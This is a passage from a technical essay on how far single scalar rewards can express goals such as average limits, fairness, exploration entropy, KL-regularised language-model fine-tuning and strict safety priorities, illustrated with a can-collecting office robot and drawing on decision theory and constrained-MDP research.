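The best policy chooses a and b with equal probability, for an average of 5.5 cans and 0.5 complaints. To get this behaviour from a reward, the designer might subtract a penalty λ for each complaint, so that a has a reward of 1 and b has a reward of 10 − λ. The robot then always chooses b if λ is below 9 and always chooses a if λ is above 9. If λ is exactly 9, the two rewards are equal, so every mixture of a and b is optimal, including choosing b every day, which breaks the limit.

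Other rewards have the same problem, even if they can depend on the complete record of the run. Any reward gives the half-and-half policy the average of what it gives a and b, so this policy can be optimal only if a and b are too. The price of 9 therefore achieves one-environment recovery only in the weak sense that the best policy is among the optimal ones.

The designer can get around this if the robot sees a coin toss each morning and the history records it. The reward function can then give a higher reward for searching the kitchen after heads and the corridor after tails, so that only the policy that follows the coin is optimal. This isn't much help, because the designer has to work out the best policy first and the reward function merely encodes it.

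In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right price solves the problem. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If every policy that never randomises is worse than the best one in the constrained problem, no single reward can make the best policy the only optimal one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only doing the same leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing strategy. Similarly, of the policies tied at a price of 9, only the half-and-half policy remains a good answer if the price can change in response.

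Bowling and colleagues use an example with four histories to show that constrained MDPs break both axioms. The agent maximises a base reward while keeping the average of a second reward at zero or above:

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR meets the limit, so it is better than LL, which doesn't. If each is then mixed evenly with RR, both meet the limit, and the mixture containing LL is now better because its base reward is higher (0.5 against 0.25). In the paper's continuity example, RR is mistakenly counted as breaking the limit, although its second reward is positive. Using LR instead of RR as the worst lottery fixes the example. The even mixture of RL and RR is then better than the even mixture of LR and RR, which is better than LR. But adding any chance of LR to the first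 lottery breaks the limit.

### Randomising, and what it depends on

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and a discount of zero, so only the first step counts. The agent receives a main reward and a second reward, and the second must average at least zero. In the right state, the agent gets 1 on both rewards. In the left state, it can stay and get 0 on both, or move right and get 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second.

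If the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, it should move right from there a third of the time. It then loses an average of 1/4 on the second reward, which cancels the average of 1/4 it gains from starts on the right. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move right two thirds of the time. If it always starts on the left, it should never move. How the agent should act in the left state therefore depends on how often it would have started elsewhere.

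This is the same kind of inconsistency as with the variance penalty. An agent that reapplied its goal after finding itself on the left would stay there, contrary to its plan. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best for every starting distribution, but in this example no policy that depends only on the current state is best for all of them.

The agent doesn't need to remember the past, though. For any policy, we can count how often it is expected to take each action in each state, discounting later visits. A policy that ignores the past can reproduce these counts by choosing actions in each state in the same proportions. Since every expected return is a weighted sum of the counts, the two policies have the same expected reward and meet the same limits. The constrained problem is then a linear program over the counts, which computers can solve efficiently. With n limits, some best policy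 randomises in at most n states.

Randomising can be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions websites that would choose at random what each customer sees, and autonomous cars, where randomising raises questions of accountability. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of finding a route that visits each of N places on a map once and returns to the start. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the start, and two limits force its discounted return to equal that of an agent that comes back every N steps. A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by following such a route.

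### A price that changes

If no fixed weight on a requirement works, the weight can change while the agent runs. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) include the weights in the agent's state. They first train a policy that is optimal for each possible setting of the weights, as if that setting were permanent. While the agent runs, a separate rule raises a requirement's weight when the agent falls short of that requirement and lowers it when the agent does better than required.

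Each day, the rule could add the number of complaints minus 0.5 to the robot's penalty per complaint, without letting the penalty fall below zero. Starting from a penalty of zero, the robot searches the kitchen for about 19 days, until the penalty exceeds 9. It then searches the corridor for a day, the penalty falls back to 9, and from then on the robot can alternate between the two. Its long-run averages are 5.5 cans and 0.5 complaints a day.

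Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general if some policy exceeds every requirement and the estimates of each policy's performance are unbiased. With probability one, the long-run averages along a single run meet the requirements. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where η is the step size of the price rule and B is the most by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. For the robot, this bound is 0.125 cans a day.

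The guarantee doesn't cover the policy in use at any particular moment. If the designer stopped the price from changing, the robot would go on searching only the kitchen or only the corridor. Unlike adding a running total, adding the price to the state isn't enough for an ordinary reward to enforce the limit. The agent treats each price as permanent, and the rule that changes the price enforces the limit.

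The main example is a monitoring task. An agent at its base must move to one of two regions, and an agent in a region can stay there or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at base. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves this, with a third of the time in each place. Suppose each visit to the base gives a reward of 1. If the rewards for visiting the regions are both below 1, the agent returns to base every other step. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent settles there forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

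Memory can replace the coin in this task. An agent can also divide its time equally by going to base, spending two steps in the first region, returning to base and spending two steps in the second. The changing price is a rough form of memory because it records how much more time the agent must spend in each region. In a larger version, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four different regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

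Standard *primal-dual* methods adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together during training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used one to train an agent on the monitoring task for 400,000 short runs, and the policy kept swinging between extremes. At one point it took about 8,000 runs to respond after the multiplier crossed the threshold, because the agent had to relearn what to do at the new value.

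Szepesvári attributes such swings to updating the Lagrange multiplier more slowly than the policy, as most papers on learning in constrained MDPs do. In a small test with one state and two actions, the method settled on the right mixture when the multiplier was updated faster than the policy, but kept oscillating when it was updated more slowly. The failed run on the monitoring task also used a multiplier step a tenth the size of the policy step, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the version with the faster multiplier works.

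### Treating many runs as one

If the average matters because of a yearly contract, the designer can treat the whole year as one trajectory. Suppose the robot works 200 days and the contract allows 100 complaints. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each can and subtracts 10 for each complaint after the hundredth. A day in the kitchen is then worth 10 until the robot has received 100 complaints and 0 afterwards, while a day in the corridor is always worth 1. The robot therefore spends 100 days in the kitchen and collects 1,100 cans over the year, or 5.5 a day.

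This goal is an expected utility over year-long trajectories, so it satisfies all four axioms, and the robot only has to remember the number of complaints. A limit on the expected number of complaints differs because it would also allow the robot to toss one coin in January and spend either the whole year in the kitchen or none of it. For most contracts, the limit on the actual total is probably closer to what the designer wants.

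The length of the trajectory matters a lot here. If the designer instead required each day to stay within 0.5 complaints, the robot could never use the kitchen and would average only one can.

Recent algorithms for constrained problems also keep running totals. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) stores the running constraint total z in the state and adds $\Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$ to each reward, where Φ is a penalty function and z′ is the next total. Over a run, the intermediate penalties cancel and only the first and last remain, as with the change-in-utility reward. The paper contrasts this with a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, which makes the reward minus infinity once the agent has violated the constraint. That method aims to satisfy the limit in almost every run, which is stricter than limiting the average.

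*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) presents a method that also stores the cost so far and penalises the agent for exceeding the limit. The method handles limits on the expected cost, the probability of a high cost and the tail average of the cost. On several benchmarks, it earned more reward than leading methods, enforced the limits better, or did both.

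### Why mixing can beat both options

The limit on complaints is one of a family of goals that score a lottery by the lowest of several expected utilities:

$$V(A) = \min_k E_A[u_k].$$

For the robot, the utilities correspond to the possible prices:

$$V(A) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} E_A\big[\text{cans} - \lambda(\text{complaints} - 0.5)\big].$$

If A is within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the score is the average number of cans. If A exceeds the limit, a higher price always lowers the score, so the minimum is minus infinity. (This version treats all lotteries above the limit as equally bad.)

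Goals of this form favour mixing. Let $u_k$ be the utility with the lowest average for the mixture $pA + (1-p)B$. Then

$$V(pA + (1-p)B) = pE_A[u_k] + (1-p)E_B[u_k] \;\ge\; pV(A) + (1-p)V(B).$$

The mixture is therefore at least as good as the average of its parts, and it can be better than either part, which violates independence. Under independence, if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with A in the same proportion preserves that ranking, so A is at least as good as any mixture of A and B.

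The variance penalty and the tail average are maxima of expected utilities, so in a known environment the designer could find a reward whose optimal policies were all best for the goal. The result is weaker when the goal is a minimum of expected utilities. Under mild conditions, the best lottery still maximises the expected value of some weighted combination of the utilities, but lotteries that are worse for the goal may maximise it too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this for constrained MDPs.

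*Max–min fairness* is a simple example. Suppose the robot serves two floors of the office. It can clear 10 cans from the first floor, 10 from the second, or 4 from each. The goal is to maximise the smaller of the two floors' average numbers of cans cleared. Serving only one floor scores 0 and serving both scores 4, but choosing one floor at random with equal probability scores 5, because each floor then averages 5. A weighted sum of the floors' cans makes this random policy optimal only if the floors have equal weights, and then always serving the first floor is optimal too.

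This fairness goal satisfies continuity, because the smaller of two averages changes without jumps as the probabilities change. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* links the need to randomise in constrained MDPs to their violation of both independence and continuity, while goals with strict priorities violate only continuity and need no randomising. The fairness goal violates only independence but still needs randomising, so a goal can need it without violating continuity.

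### Diversity and language models

Exploration is another case. An agent that doesn't yet know its task may try to spread its visits over as many states as possible. A common measure of spread is the *entropy* of the distribution d of its visits,

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected share of time in state s. If the robot must spend each day in one of two rooms, always choosing the same room has entropy 0, while choosing at random has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69.

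Entropy is also a minimum of expected utilities, because $H(d) = \min_q -\sum_s d(s)\ln q(s)$, where q ranges over all distributions over the states and the minimum is at q = d. If q is fixed at the even split between rooms, the reward $-\ln q(s)$ is ln 2 in either room, so every policy gets the same reward and the robot has no reason to explore.

In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of the distribution of visits. These include constrained MDPs and pure exploration, which can be posed as minimising negative entropy. They show that Markov rewards that stay the same over time cannot express these goals in general.

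Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often use a related penalty. They reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started with. The goal is

$$V(\pi) = E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer y, $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are its probabilities under the new and reference models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second expectation is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

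Suppose a question has two equally good answers, each with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/2 under the reference model. With β = 0.5, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.65. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 1. This even mixture scores higher than either of the two models it combines, so the goal violates independence.

With the penalty, the best policy can even give a worse answer some of the time. If the second answer earns 0 instead of 1, the best policy still gives it with probability 0.12 and scores 0.72, compared with 0.65 for always giving the better answer.

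In practice, a trainer can score each sampled answer by $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. Unlike an ordinary reward, this score depends on the model's current probabilities, so it changes as the model learns. At the best policy in the example, both answers score 0.72. If the trainer fixed the scores at these values, every policy over the two answers would be optimal.

A developer might also train a language model to be as helpful as possible while limiting the average harm of its answers. This limit has the same structure as the limit on complaints and allows the same dilution. The model could give seriously harmful answers to a small share of requests if its other answers were harmless enough to keep the average within the limit. A developer who finds this unacceptable could penalize the harm in each answer, which would make the goal one of maximizing expected utility, or rule out certain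 answers altogether.

### Averaging before or after combining

In the fairness example, the robot first averages each floor's cans over its possible runs and then takes the smaller average. It could instead take the smaller number in each run and average that. For a function f and returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the two goals are

$$f\big(E[G_1], E[G_2]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\big[f(G_1, G_2)\big].$$

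A fairness goal can measure the lower of the two floors' average can counts, or the average of the lower count in each run. These two measures rank the robot's policies differently. If the robot chooses a floor at random, each floor averages 5 cans cleared, but in every run one floor has no cans cleared. This policy scores 5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Clearing 4 cans from each floor scores 4 on both.

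The second goal is an expected utility for any f, so the robot only needs to record how many cans it has collected from each floor. The first goal breaks independence whenever a mixture of two lotteries scores strictly higher than both of them. When f is a weighted sum, the two goals give every lottery the same score, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

A designer who wants fairness should decide whether each run has to be fair or only the average over runs. Some people also value a fair chance in itself, which raises the question of whether to count the coin toss as part of the outcome. Similarly, a designer who wants a robot to explore both rooms every day can reward variety within each run rather than use the entropy goal, which a robot can satisfy by picking one room at random and staying there.

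*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways to specify a goal, including methods that use each order of averaging. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it checks whether one method can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state.

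When averaging over trajectories comes last, a function of a single return can express as much as any function from trajectories to numbers. The proof uses rewards and a discount that give every trajectory a different return. Each return then identifies one trajectory, so the function can assign that trajectory any number. The function may have to be very irregular, so the result gives little information about which goals are practical to optimise.

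When the return from each reward is averaged over trajectories before the returns are combined, multiple rewards can express any numerical score of a policy's lottery over trajectories. The construction uses a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions.

Averaging over trajectories before scoring can break independence even with a single reward. For example, suppose a goal scores 1 if an event has probability at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Lotteries that give the event probabilities of 1 and 0.5 are then equally good. Mixing each evenly with a lottery in which the event never happens lowers the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.25, and only the first still reaches the threshold. This goal therefore can't be expressed as maximizing the expected value of any function from trajectories to numbers.

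### When one Markov reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate give a general answer for goals that depend only on the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ of several Markov rewards. If any Markov reward ranks all the policies in an environment as the goal does, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

Discounted visit counts help explain why. If two policies have the same expected return on every original reward, the goal ranks them equally, so the new reward must also give them equal returns. All these returns are linear functions of the counts. If a linear function cannot change while k others stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

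Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version allows infinitely many trajectories and covers only the lotteries that policies in the environment can produce.

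The theorem makes it easy to test particular goals. A Markov reward can express max–min fairness only if the same original reward has the lowest expected return under every policy, so that the others never matter. It can express a limit only in special cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A third goal scores policies by how many rewards reach given thresholds. No Markov reward can express this goal if some policies meet a threshold that others miss.

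Skalse and Abate explain the result for max–min fairness by suggesting that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. But their version of the goal compares expected returns, and Szepesvári's argument about visit counts shows that a randomised policy without memory can always do as well as one with memory, so the obstacle is the need to randomise.

In their theorem, a reward must reproduce the goal's ranking of all policies in a known environment, which is a stronger requirement than one-environment recovery but weaker than full recovery. No history-dependent reward meets even this intermediate requirement for the limit on complaints. The robot can produce all the lotteries that broke independence by choosing among a, b and d at random, so no expected return can match the goal's ranking of its policies.

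None of the 17 methods compared is both a universal replacement for Markov rewards and easy to optimise. Reward machines, linear temporal logic, long-run average reward, a function applied to an expected return, and rewards with a penalty on the policy's action probabilities can each express some goal that the other four cannot. Linear temporal logic can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, because each policy either satisfies the formula or fails it. The most expressive methods can express every goal that the methods below them can, but there is probably no practical way to optimise them in general.

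These results also apply to systems that learn a reward from human judgements. Many of them fit a model that assigns a number to each transition, which assumes that a Markov reward can express what people want. If the people judging the robot care about its average number of complaints over many days, more data will not make that assumption true.

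## Strict priorities and absolute prohibitions

A limit on average complaints still allows some complaints. For a few events, a designer may want a rule without exceptions, such as "never knock anyone over". But nearly every plan has some chance of knocking someone over, so the designer also has to decide how the rule applies to probabilities, and that decision determines which axioms the goal breaks.

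### Three meanings of "never"

A *penalty goal* subtracts a large fixed number from the return if there is a collision. A *priority goal* ranks lotteries by how low their chance of a collision is, and uses average cans only to break ties. A *zero-tolerance goal* ranks every lottery with any chance of a collision below every lottery with none. It ranks collision-free lotteries by average cans, and the rest only by how low their chance of a collision is.

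Suppose lotteries A and B give one can and two cans for certain, respectively. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that each has a 1 percent chance of a collision, which ends the day with no cans.

| Goal | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 | B, D, A, C |
| Priority | B, A, D, C |
| Zero tolerance | B, A, then C and D tied |

With a penalty above 98, the penalty goal would rank these four lotteries the same way as the priority goal. The penalty goal ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms whatever the size of the penalty.

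The other two goals break continuity, just as refusing any risk of a rescue did. B is better than A, and A is better than a certain collision, but every mixture of B with a collision is worse than A.

The priority goal satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in their collision chances and average number of cans by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The zero-tolerance goal violates independence, because B is better than A but D only ties with C. It still satisfies weak independence, since mixing in a third lottery can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

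Colaço Carr and colleagues express the zero-tolerance goal as a formula. For an unacceptable event E, a lottery A scores

$$\varphi(A) = \begin{cases} E_A[u] & \text{if } A(E) = 0,\\ \beta e^{A(E)} & \text{if } A(E) > 0,\end{cases}$$

where $A(E)$ is the probability of the event and β is a number lower than every value of u. (β should also be negative, a condition the paper leaves out. With a positive β, a larger chance of the event would raise the score.)

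The tie between C and D matters when the robot can't avoid all risk. Suppose it has to cross a crowded hall in the morning, with a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, and can then collect either one can or two. The zero-tolerance goal ranks the two plans equally at the start of the day, but ranks two cans higher once the robot has crossed safely. A designer who compares plans only at the start could therefore install the one-can plan. The priority goal ranks two cans higher from the start.

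### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the theorem for n possible outcomes. A preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_K$, with K smaller than n, such that

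$$A \succsim B \iff \big(E_A[u_1], \dots, E_A[u_K]\big) \ge_{\text{lex}} \big(E_B[u_1], \dots, E_B[u_K]\big).$$

The *lexicographic* order $\ge_{\text{lex}}$ ranks two lists by the first entry where they differ, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter where they differ.

In one example, drawn from the economist John Chipman's work on investment, an investor first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and then, among gambles with equal probabilities of bankruptcy, maximises expected wealth. $u_1$ is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for every other outcome, and $u_2$ is wealth. The robot's priority goal has the same form.

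The proof uses changes from one lottery to another. With n outcomes, these changes span n − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Independence implies that any positive combination of improvements is an improvement, so the improvements form a cone. By a standard theorem in geometry, there is a flat surface through the origin with every improvement on the same side or on the surface itself. This surface defines $u_1$. Improvements on the surface leave the average of $u_1$ unchanged and form a cone in fewer dimensions. Repeating the step on that cone gives $u_2$, and so on. Each step removes at least one dimension, so there are at most n − 1 ranks, or two for the robot's three outcomes (two cans, one can and a collision).

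The utilities in the list are less unique than an ordinary utility. We can add any multiple of $u_1$ to $u_2$ without changing the ranking, because $u_2$ matters only when two lotteries tie on $u_1$. For instance, subtracting 50 cans per collision from $u_2$ would have no effect on the ranking.

In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Peter Fishburn grouped the gaps between better and worse lotteries into classes and derived the hierarchy from those classes. For the robot, the gap between one can and two falls in a lower class than the gap between one can and a collision.

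The bound of n − 1 ranks sets no finite limit if there are infinitely many outcomes. Blume and colleagues note that the list of utilities may then be infinitely long unless an extra axiom keeps the number of ranks finite. This affects agents whose runs have no maximum length, because even a robot with a single possible event then has infinitely many possible runs, one for each number of steps.

### Safety First

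*Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends Hausner's theorem to agents that act over many steps. It identifies a simple condition, *Safety First*, under which the agent needs a reward with two parts rather than a single one. Under this condition, one outcome is unsafe, and a lottery with a higher probability of avoiding it is always better. The paper also assumes independence for all lotteries, continuity for lotteries over safe outcomes, and at least two safe outcomes that are not equally good. Continuity then fails for lotteries in general, by the argument about A, B and a collision.

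Any lottery that has a chance of being safe consists of a probability α of safety and a lottery p over the safe outcomes. Its utility is the pair

$$u = \big(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\,u'(p)\big),$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes. The first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second entry counts only when two lotteries have the same α, and it then ranks them by their expected utility given safety.

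To get rewards for individual steps, the paper adds the memorylessness axiom, which in this version also allows some events to make everything that follows irrelevant. An unsafe event gives utility (−1, 0). Putting any other event e, if it doesn't end the run, in front of a history τ gives

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ r(e) \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r(e) & \gamma(e) \end{pmatrix} u(\tau).$$

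This resembles the ordinary recursion for a discounted return, with a matrix instead of a discount factor. The zero in the top right keeps cans from affecting the first rank. The 1 in the top left means a collision counts fully however late it comes. A discount factor of 0.99 there would make a collision after 100 steps count only 0.37 times as much as one now.

The $r(e)$ in the bottom left cancels rewards from runs that end badly. If the robot finds two cans and then hits someone, the second entry is 2 + 2 × (−1) + γ(e) × 0 = 0. All runs with a collision are equally bad, whatever the robot collected beforehand.

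If the robot keeps working after hitting someone, it has no reason to avoid hitting another person, because all unsafe outcomes are equally bad. A designer can fix this by putting the expected number of collisions in the first rank instead of the probability of at least one.

For Safety First, the number of ranks is two however many trajectories there are, because the axioms assume continuity among the safe ones. In the paper's general version, completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness lead to a finite number d of ranks. The proof takes d from the lexicographic theorem for a single choice, but that step needs another assumption when runs can be of unlimited length. Suppose a designer wants runs to end early and gives strict priority to the chance of ending after no steps, then after one step, then after two, and so on. This goal satisfies all four axioms. It is memoryless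 because adding one event to the front of every run makes each run one step longer and leaves the ranking unchanged. But each additional step needs its own rank, so no finite d is enough.

### Planning with two ranks

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that for a lexicographic goal in an environment with finitely many states and actions, some policy that picks one fixed action in each state is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs with finitely many states and actions also have such a policy, but problems with limits on expected cost can lack one.

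The proof handles one rank at a time. It first finds the best achievable value of the first rank in each state and deletes every action that doesn't achieve it. The remaining policies all have the same first-rank value, so optimizing the second rank is an ordinary reward problem on a smaller set of actions. Suppose the robot has three routes with collision chances of 0, 0 and 0.001 that yield 1, 2 and 10 cans. The first step deletes the third route, and the next step picks the second route.

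The theorem assumes that every multiplier on the diagonal of the matrix is below 1, but Safety First requires the first one to equal 1. The conclusion still holds if the second multiplier is below 1. In each state, some actions keep the chance of a collision as low as possible, and an agent that always takes one of these never ends up with a higher chance. Deleting the other actions is therefore still correct.

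### How large a penalty has to be

Full recovery is impossible for the priority goal because it violates continuity, but a large penalty might still be enough in one environment. Suppose the robot can work in the lobby for a year, collecting 1,000 cans with a collision chance of 0.0010, or in the archive, collecting 1 can with a chance of 0.0009. The priority goal favours the archive. With a penalty λ, the robot chooses the archive only if

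$$1 - 0.0009\lambda > 1000 - 0.0010\lambda,$$

so λ has to be above 9,990,000. If the two chances differed by 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, λ would have to be above 99,900,000. The gap can be as small as we like, so no penalty works in every environment.

In a known environment with finitely many deterministic policies, there is a gap between the lowest collision chance and the next lowest. If the collision penalty is larger than the range of possible rewards divided by this gap, every optimal policy is also best under the priority goal. This is one-environment recovery in the strict sense, but the designer has to know the gap to choose the penalty.

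When the robot's options are continuous, there may be no smallest gap between their collision probabilities. Suppose the robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, collects v cans on average, and has a collision with probability $0.01v^2$. Under the priority goal, it should stand still. With a collision penalty λ of at least 50, the best speed is 50/λ. A penalty of a million reduces this to 0.00005, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. A reward for standing still would work, but only because the designer has written the answer into the reward.

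Large penalties also make learning harder. With a penalty of 9,990,000, a few collisions dominate the average return. The lobby and archive example takes about 190,000 runs of each plan before the random error in the difference between their average penalties shrinks to the 999 cans that separate them. A learner that tracks collisions and cans separately needs as many runs to tell the plans' collision probabilities apart, but its estimate of the cans stays accurate.

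Several learning methods keep the ranks separate. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced techniques that maximise one reward, then maximise a second without lowering the first, and so on. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rank safety above reward for physical systems that must learn from existing data because unsafe trials are unacceptable. They argue that methods which trade safety off against reward often lack a mechanism to stop safety from drifting.

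Estimates almost never tie exactly, though, so a learner that follows the priority rule to the letter would rarely get to the second rank. The obvious remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can violate transitivity, which every other goal considered so far satisfies. Suppose the robot ignores differences of up to 0.0001:

| Route | Collision chance | Cans |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.00100 | 3 |
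| Middle | 0.00093 | 2 |
| Slow | 0.00086 | 1 |

The fast route beats the middle one and the middle route beats the slow one, because in each pair the risks are close enough to count as equal and the faster route yields more cans. But the slow route beats the fast one, because their risks differ by 0.00014, which is too much to count as equal.

### Returns without a bound

Even without a strict priority, a goal of maximizing expected return can violate continuity if returns have no upper bound and a lottery may have infinitely many outcomes.

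Suppose lottery S gives 2 cans with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of cans, so that number is infinite. S is therefore better than two cans for certain, which is better than one can for certain. Continuity requires some mixture of S and one can to be exactly as good as two cans. But any mixture with a positive chance of S has an infinite expected number of cans and is better than two cans, while a mixture with no chance of S is one can for certain, which is worse.

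The goal also violates independence, because an even mixture of two cans and S ties with an even mixture of one can and S. It still satisfies weak independence. So it breaks the same axioms as the zero-tolerance goal, but with an infinitely good prospect instead of an unacceptable one.

This can happen even if the rewards do not grow. If a robot earns 1 per step without discounting and the probability that a run lasts at least n steps is 1/n, its expected return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Discounting prevents this if the rewards are bounded. With rewards of at most 10 per step and a discount of 0.99, no return can exceed 1,000. The problem also disappears if the designer considers only lotteries over finitely many trajectories, as the basic version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does.

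### When tiny risks decide everything

The main objection to strict priorities is that almost everything an agent does changes the chance of a serious harm at least slightly. A robot with the priority goal would choose the archive over the lobby even if this lowered the chance of a collision by only one in a trillion. It would never move if standing still were safest, and it would lock everyone out of the corridor if that were safer still, however inconvenient this was.

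Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pressed this point in 2006 against moral theories with absolute prohibitions, and Michael Huemer extended it in 2010 to theories that give one value strict priority over another. In Jackson and Smith's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory forbids killing an innocent person but allows killing someone who is trying to murder ten others. The rescuer is nearly, but not completely, certain that the skier intends to kill the ten. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of killing an innocent person, it seems to rule out every act of defence.

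In reply, *VNM expected utility theory* accepts that the first rank decides nearly everything but denies that this is a problem. Its example is someone who prefers green socks to red ones but would not give up any chance of immortality for them. If the choice of socks seems to make no difference to the chance of immortality, an agent with this strict priority should normally keep thinking until it finds a difference. The preference for green matters only in rare cases, such as when time runs out. The essay concludes that the first rank behaves almost exactly like an ordinary utility, so dropping continuity changes little in practice.

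This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it won't reassure a designer who wanted the robot to collect cans. If the second rank almost never matters, the designer has in effect built a robot that only minimises collisions.

A more common reply is to ignore risks below a threshold. Suppose a plan is acceptable if its chance of a collision is at most 0.001, acceptable plans rank above unacceptable ones, and the robot compares acceptable plans by their average number of cans. This is a limit on expected cost, where the expected cost is the chance of a collision, so it violates weak independence and continuity for the same reasons as the limit on complaints. Mixing a plan that is too risky with staying idle on the charger can bring the overall chance of a collision under the threshold.

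Jackson and Smith's argument against thresholds uses two skiers. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either one, but may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84 percent. In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, because each skier has a separate claim not to be shot. This removes the conflict between allowing either shot and forbidding both, but it doesn't restore independence, since mixing in a harmless option still lowers the risk to each person.

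The designer could also apply the threshold to the whole run, which gives the robot a risk budget. The robot then has the same problem with replanning as a robot with a variance penalty. If it uses up a budget of 0.001 in the morning without a collision, it can recalculate in the afternoon and find its budget full again. A robot that used up one such budget every day for 1,000 days would have a 63 percent chance of at least one collision.

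A finite penalty avoids these problems, and with bounded returns it can also act like a threshold. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1,000 cans and the penalty for a collision is 1,000,000. The robot can gain at most 1,000 extra cans by changing plans, so it never accepts more than 0.001 of additional collision risk. For one extra can, it accepts at most one in a million. This satisfies every axiom. The remaining objection is that enough extra cans could still outweigh a collision. Someone who thinks no number of cans could do so will reject the penalty, but I think most designers would accept it, because the robot never takes a large risk for any reward it could earn.

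A prohibition can also apply to the agent's own acts rather than to events that depend partly on chance. Suppose the rule is "never open the server room", and the robot always has something else it can do. Many plans can then have exactly zero chance of breaking the rule, and the robot chooses among them by its second priority. The designer can enforce this rule by removing the action from the robot's options.

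A penalty also works much better for acts. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 is enough in every environment. Any run in which the robot opens the door has a total below zero, so the robot always does better by choosing something else at that moment. Every optimal policy for this reward therefore obeys the rule and collects as many cans as the rule allows. This is still not full recovery, because the reward can rank two disobedient policies in the wrong order. For example, it ranks a policy that opens the door with probability 0.0010 and collects 1,000 cans above one that opens it with probability 0.0009 and collects 1.

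### "Never" in two companies' documents

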